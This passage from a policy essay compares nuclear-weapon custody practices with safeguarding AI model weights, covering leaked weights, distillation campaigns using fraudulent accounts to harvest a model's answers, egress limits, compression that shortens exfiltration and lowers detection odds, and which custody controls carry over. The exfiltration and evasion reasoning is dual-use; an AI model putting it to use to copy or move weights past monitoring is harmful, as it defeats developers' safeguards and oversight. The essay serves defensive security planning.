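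In both cases, the developer had shared the weights with outsiders it trusted. A two-person rule at the developer's own offices would have made no difference, because the recipients already had readable copies. Key release to an enclave might have prevented both leaks, but it would have been an odd choice for LLaMA, which researchers were meant to study and modify.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they are published, which leaves governments to look for other chokepoints. But a spy or competitor who steals weights has good reason not to publish them. Police who catch the thief on the way home might therefore recover the only stolen copy, though they couldn't prove that there were no others. The case for a fast response is as strong as it is for a missing warhead, even though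 the owner can never be as sure that it worked.

### Distillation needs no key

Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model can be partly copied by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Competitors, too, can copy some of a model's ability without its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including those three, of making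 distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3 gained some of Fable's ability without Moonshot needing Fable's weights.

Distilling a model is less useful than stealing its weights. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Whoever distills a model also still has to pay for training, whereas a thief gets a finished model. But Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the loss of those safeguards is one of the main harms that weight custody is supposed to prevent.

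An egress limit offers little protection. If each of those 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes a token, they would total 64 GB of text, about 3% of the size of a 2 TB model. They are ordinary output and would look like it, and a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry them all in about 14 hours.

Dual-key custody protects the weights, but the recipient of a transfer is entitled to the model's answers. An agency could keep the weights locked in an enclave, follow every rule about keys, and still use the recorded answers to train its own model. The company could refuse the next renewal, but it couldn't take back the answers. The American agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive. A company can't easily do either on a classified network where it isn't allowed to see the prompts. The contract could ban training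 on the answers, and the approved software could count queries so that the company would at least know the total before it renewed.

### Stolen models get old

AI Frontiers points out that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous political importance, while an AI model's value depends on how well it performs. A rival who steals a leading model may hold an advantage for only months, until better models appear.

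Models lose value as they age, so stealing one slowly is less worthwhile. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a gradual leak over months or years, after which the reassembled model may no longer be valuable. Ageing also makes long-term secrecy less important for model weights than for bomb designs. A key that leaks after five years unlocks only a five-year-old model, which will probably have little military value.

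A model that can help a criminal write malicious software can still do so after a better model comes out. Ageing therefore protects a company's commercial position more than it protects the public. Ageing also gives officials a reason to hurry. An agency that waits six months for a court to rule on its demand may win access to a model it no longer wants, so it will be tempted to seize the weights before the court rules.

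### The best case for the comparison

Defenders of the comparison can reply that weights are harder to steal and use than most files. Using weights at scale requires large computing clusters, so chips play a role somewhat like that of enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* develops this analogy and finds that chips are in some ways easier to control. Each of the sensitive goods on one international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Baker similarly concludes that, with enough preparation, checking how countries use AI chips need not be harder than nuclear inspections were. AI Frontiers is less hopeful, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China.

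A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, but this mostly limits how many people the thief can serve. Running a model takes far less computing than training it. A trillion weights at half a byte each would fit in the memory of seven H100s, and servers with eight are a standard product. A lone engineer would have to buy or rent one, which leaves a record. For a government with its own data centres, the expense would be small.

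Large files are also slow to move in secret, but compression is weakening this defence. Brown and colleagues compressed models much further than anyone would for normal use, then repaired the damage with extra training. One small model, with 1.5 billion weights, shrank about sixteenfold and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test. The repair took about 0.01% as much data as the original training. They also found signs that larger models compress better, but didn't run the full procedure on a frontier model.

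If the result holds at that scale, RAND's advice to treat a model as a tenth of its real size is not cautious enough. Sending 2 TB through a 10-megabit connection takes 18.5 days, while sending a sixteenth of that takes 28 hours. A shorter transfer also improves the thief's chance of avoiding detection, which Brown and colleagues calculate as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft lasting 180 days goes undetected about 16% of the time, and one lasting 11 days about 89% of the time.

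Their calculation leaves out physical insiders with a drive, who are the people a transfer puts in the room with the weights.

The strongest argument for the comparison is that transferring weights is much more like moving a warhead than like running an AI company in three respects: the event is short and planned, few people need access, and nobody has to use the model in transit. Strict procedures are therefore practical for custodians.

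### What custodians can borrow

| Nuclear practice | For weights | Reason or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Two qualified people present | Carries over for packing and loading | Both must be able to read the commands |
| Screening, and limits on who may form a pair | Carries over | The risks from people are much the same |
| Independent check by the recipient | Carries over | Catches a wrong or swapped file, but not a secret copy |
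| Two organisations with separate orders | Carries over | Works only while neither side has a readable copy |
| Inventory | Needs a substitute | Logs of file reads and key releases |
| Numbered seals | Need a substitute | Hashes to detect swaps, watermarks to trace leaks |
| PAL | Needs a substitute | Key release to an enclave, with renewal |
| Tamper response | Needs a substitute | Erasing a key share, which disables only encrypted copies |
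| Approval of each use | Fails for ordinary use | Approve new copies and software changes instead |
| Recovering what was stolen | Fails | The thief may have other copies |
| Guarding the object to protect what it can do | Fails against distillation | Limits on queries help a little |

Nuclear practices that govern people carry over best to files. They are cheap, and a company can adopt them without waiting for new chips. The substitutes for PALs and tamper responses are more demanding, and an organisation that bought them without reducing its number of readable copies of the weights would waste much of its money.

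According to Baker's history, the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A company and an agency could likewise rehearse a transfer with an old model that isn't worth stealing, to find out which seals, keys and people fail before they transfer a valuable one.
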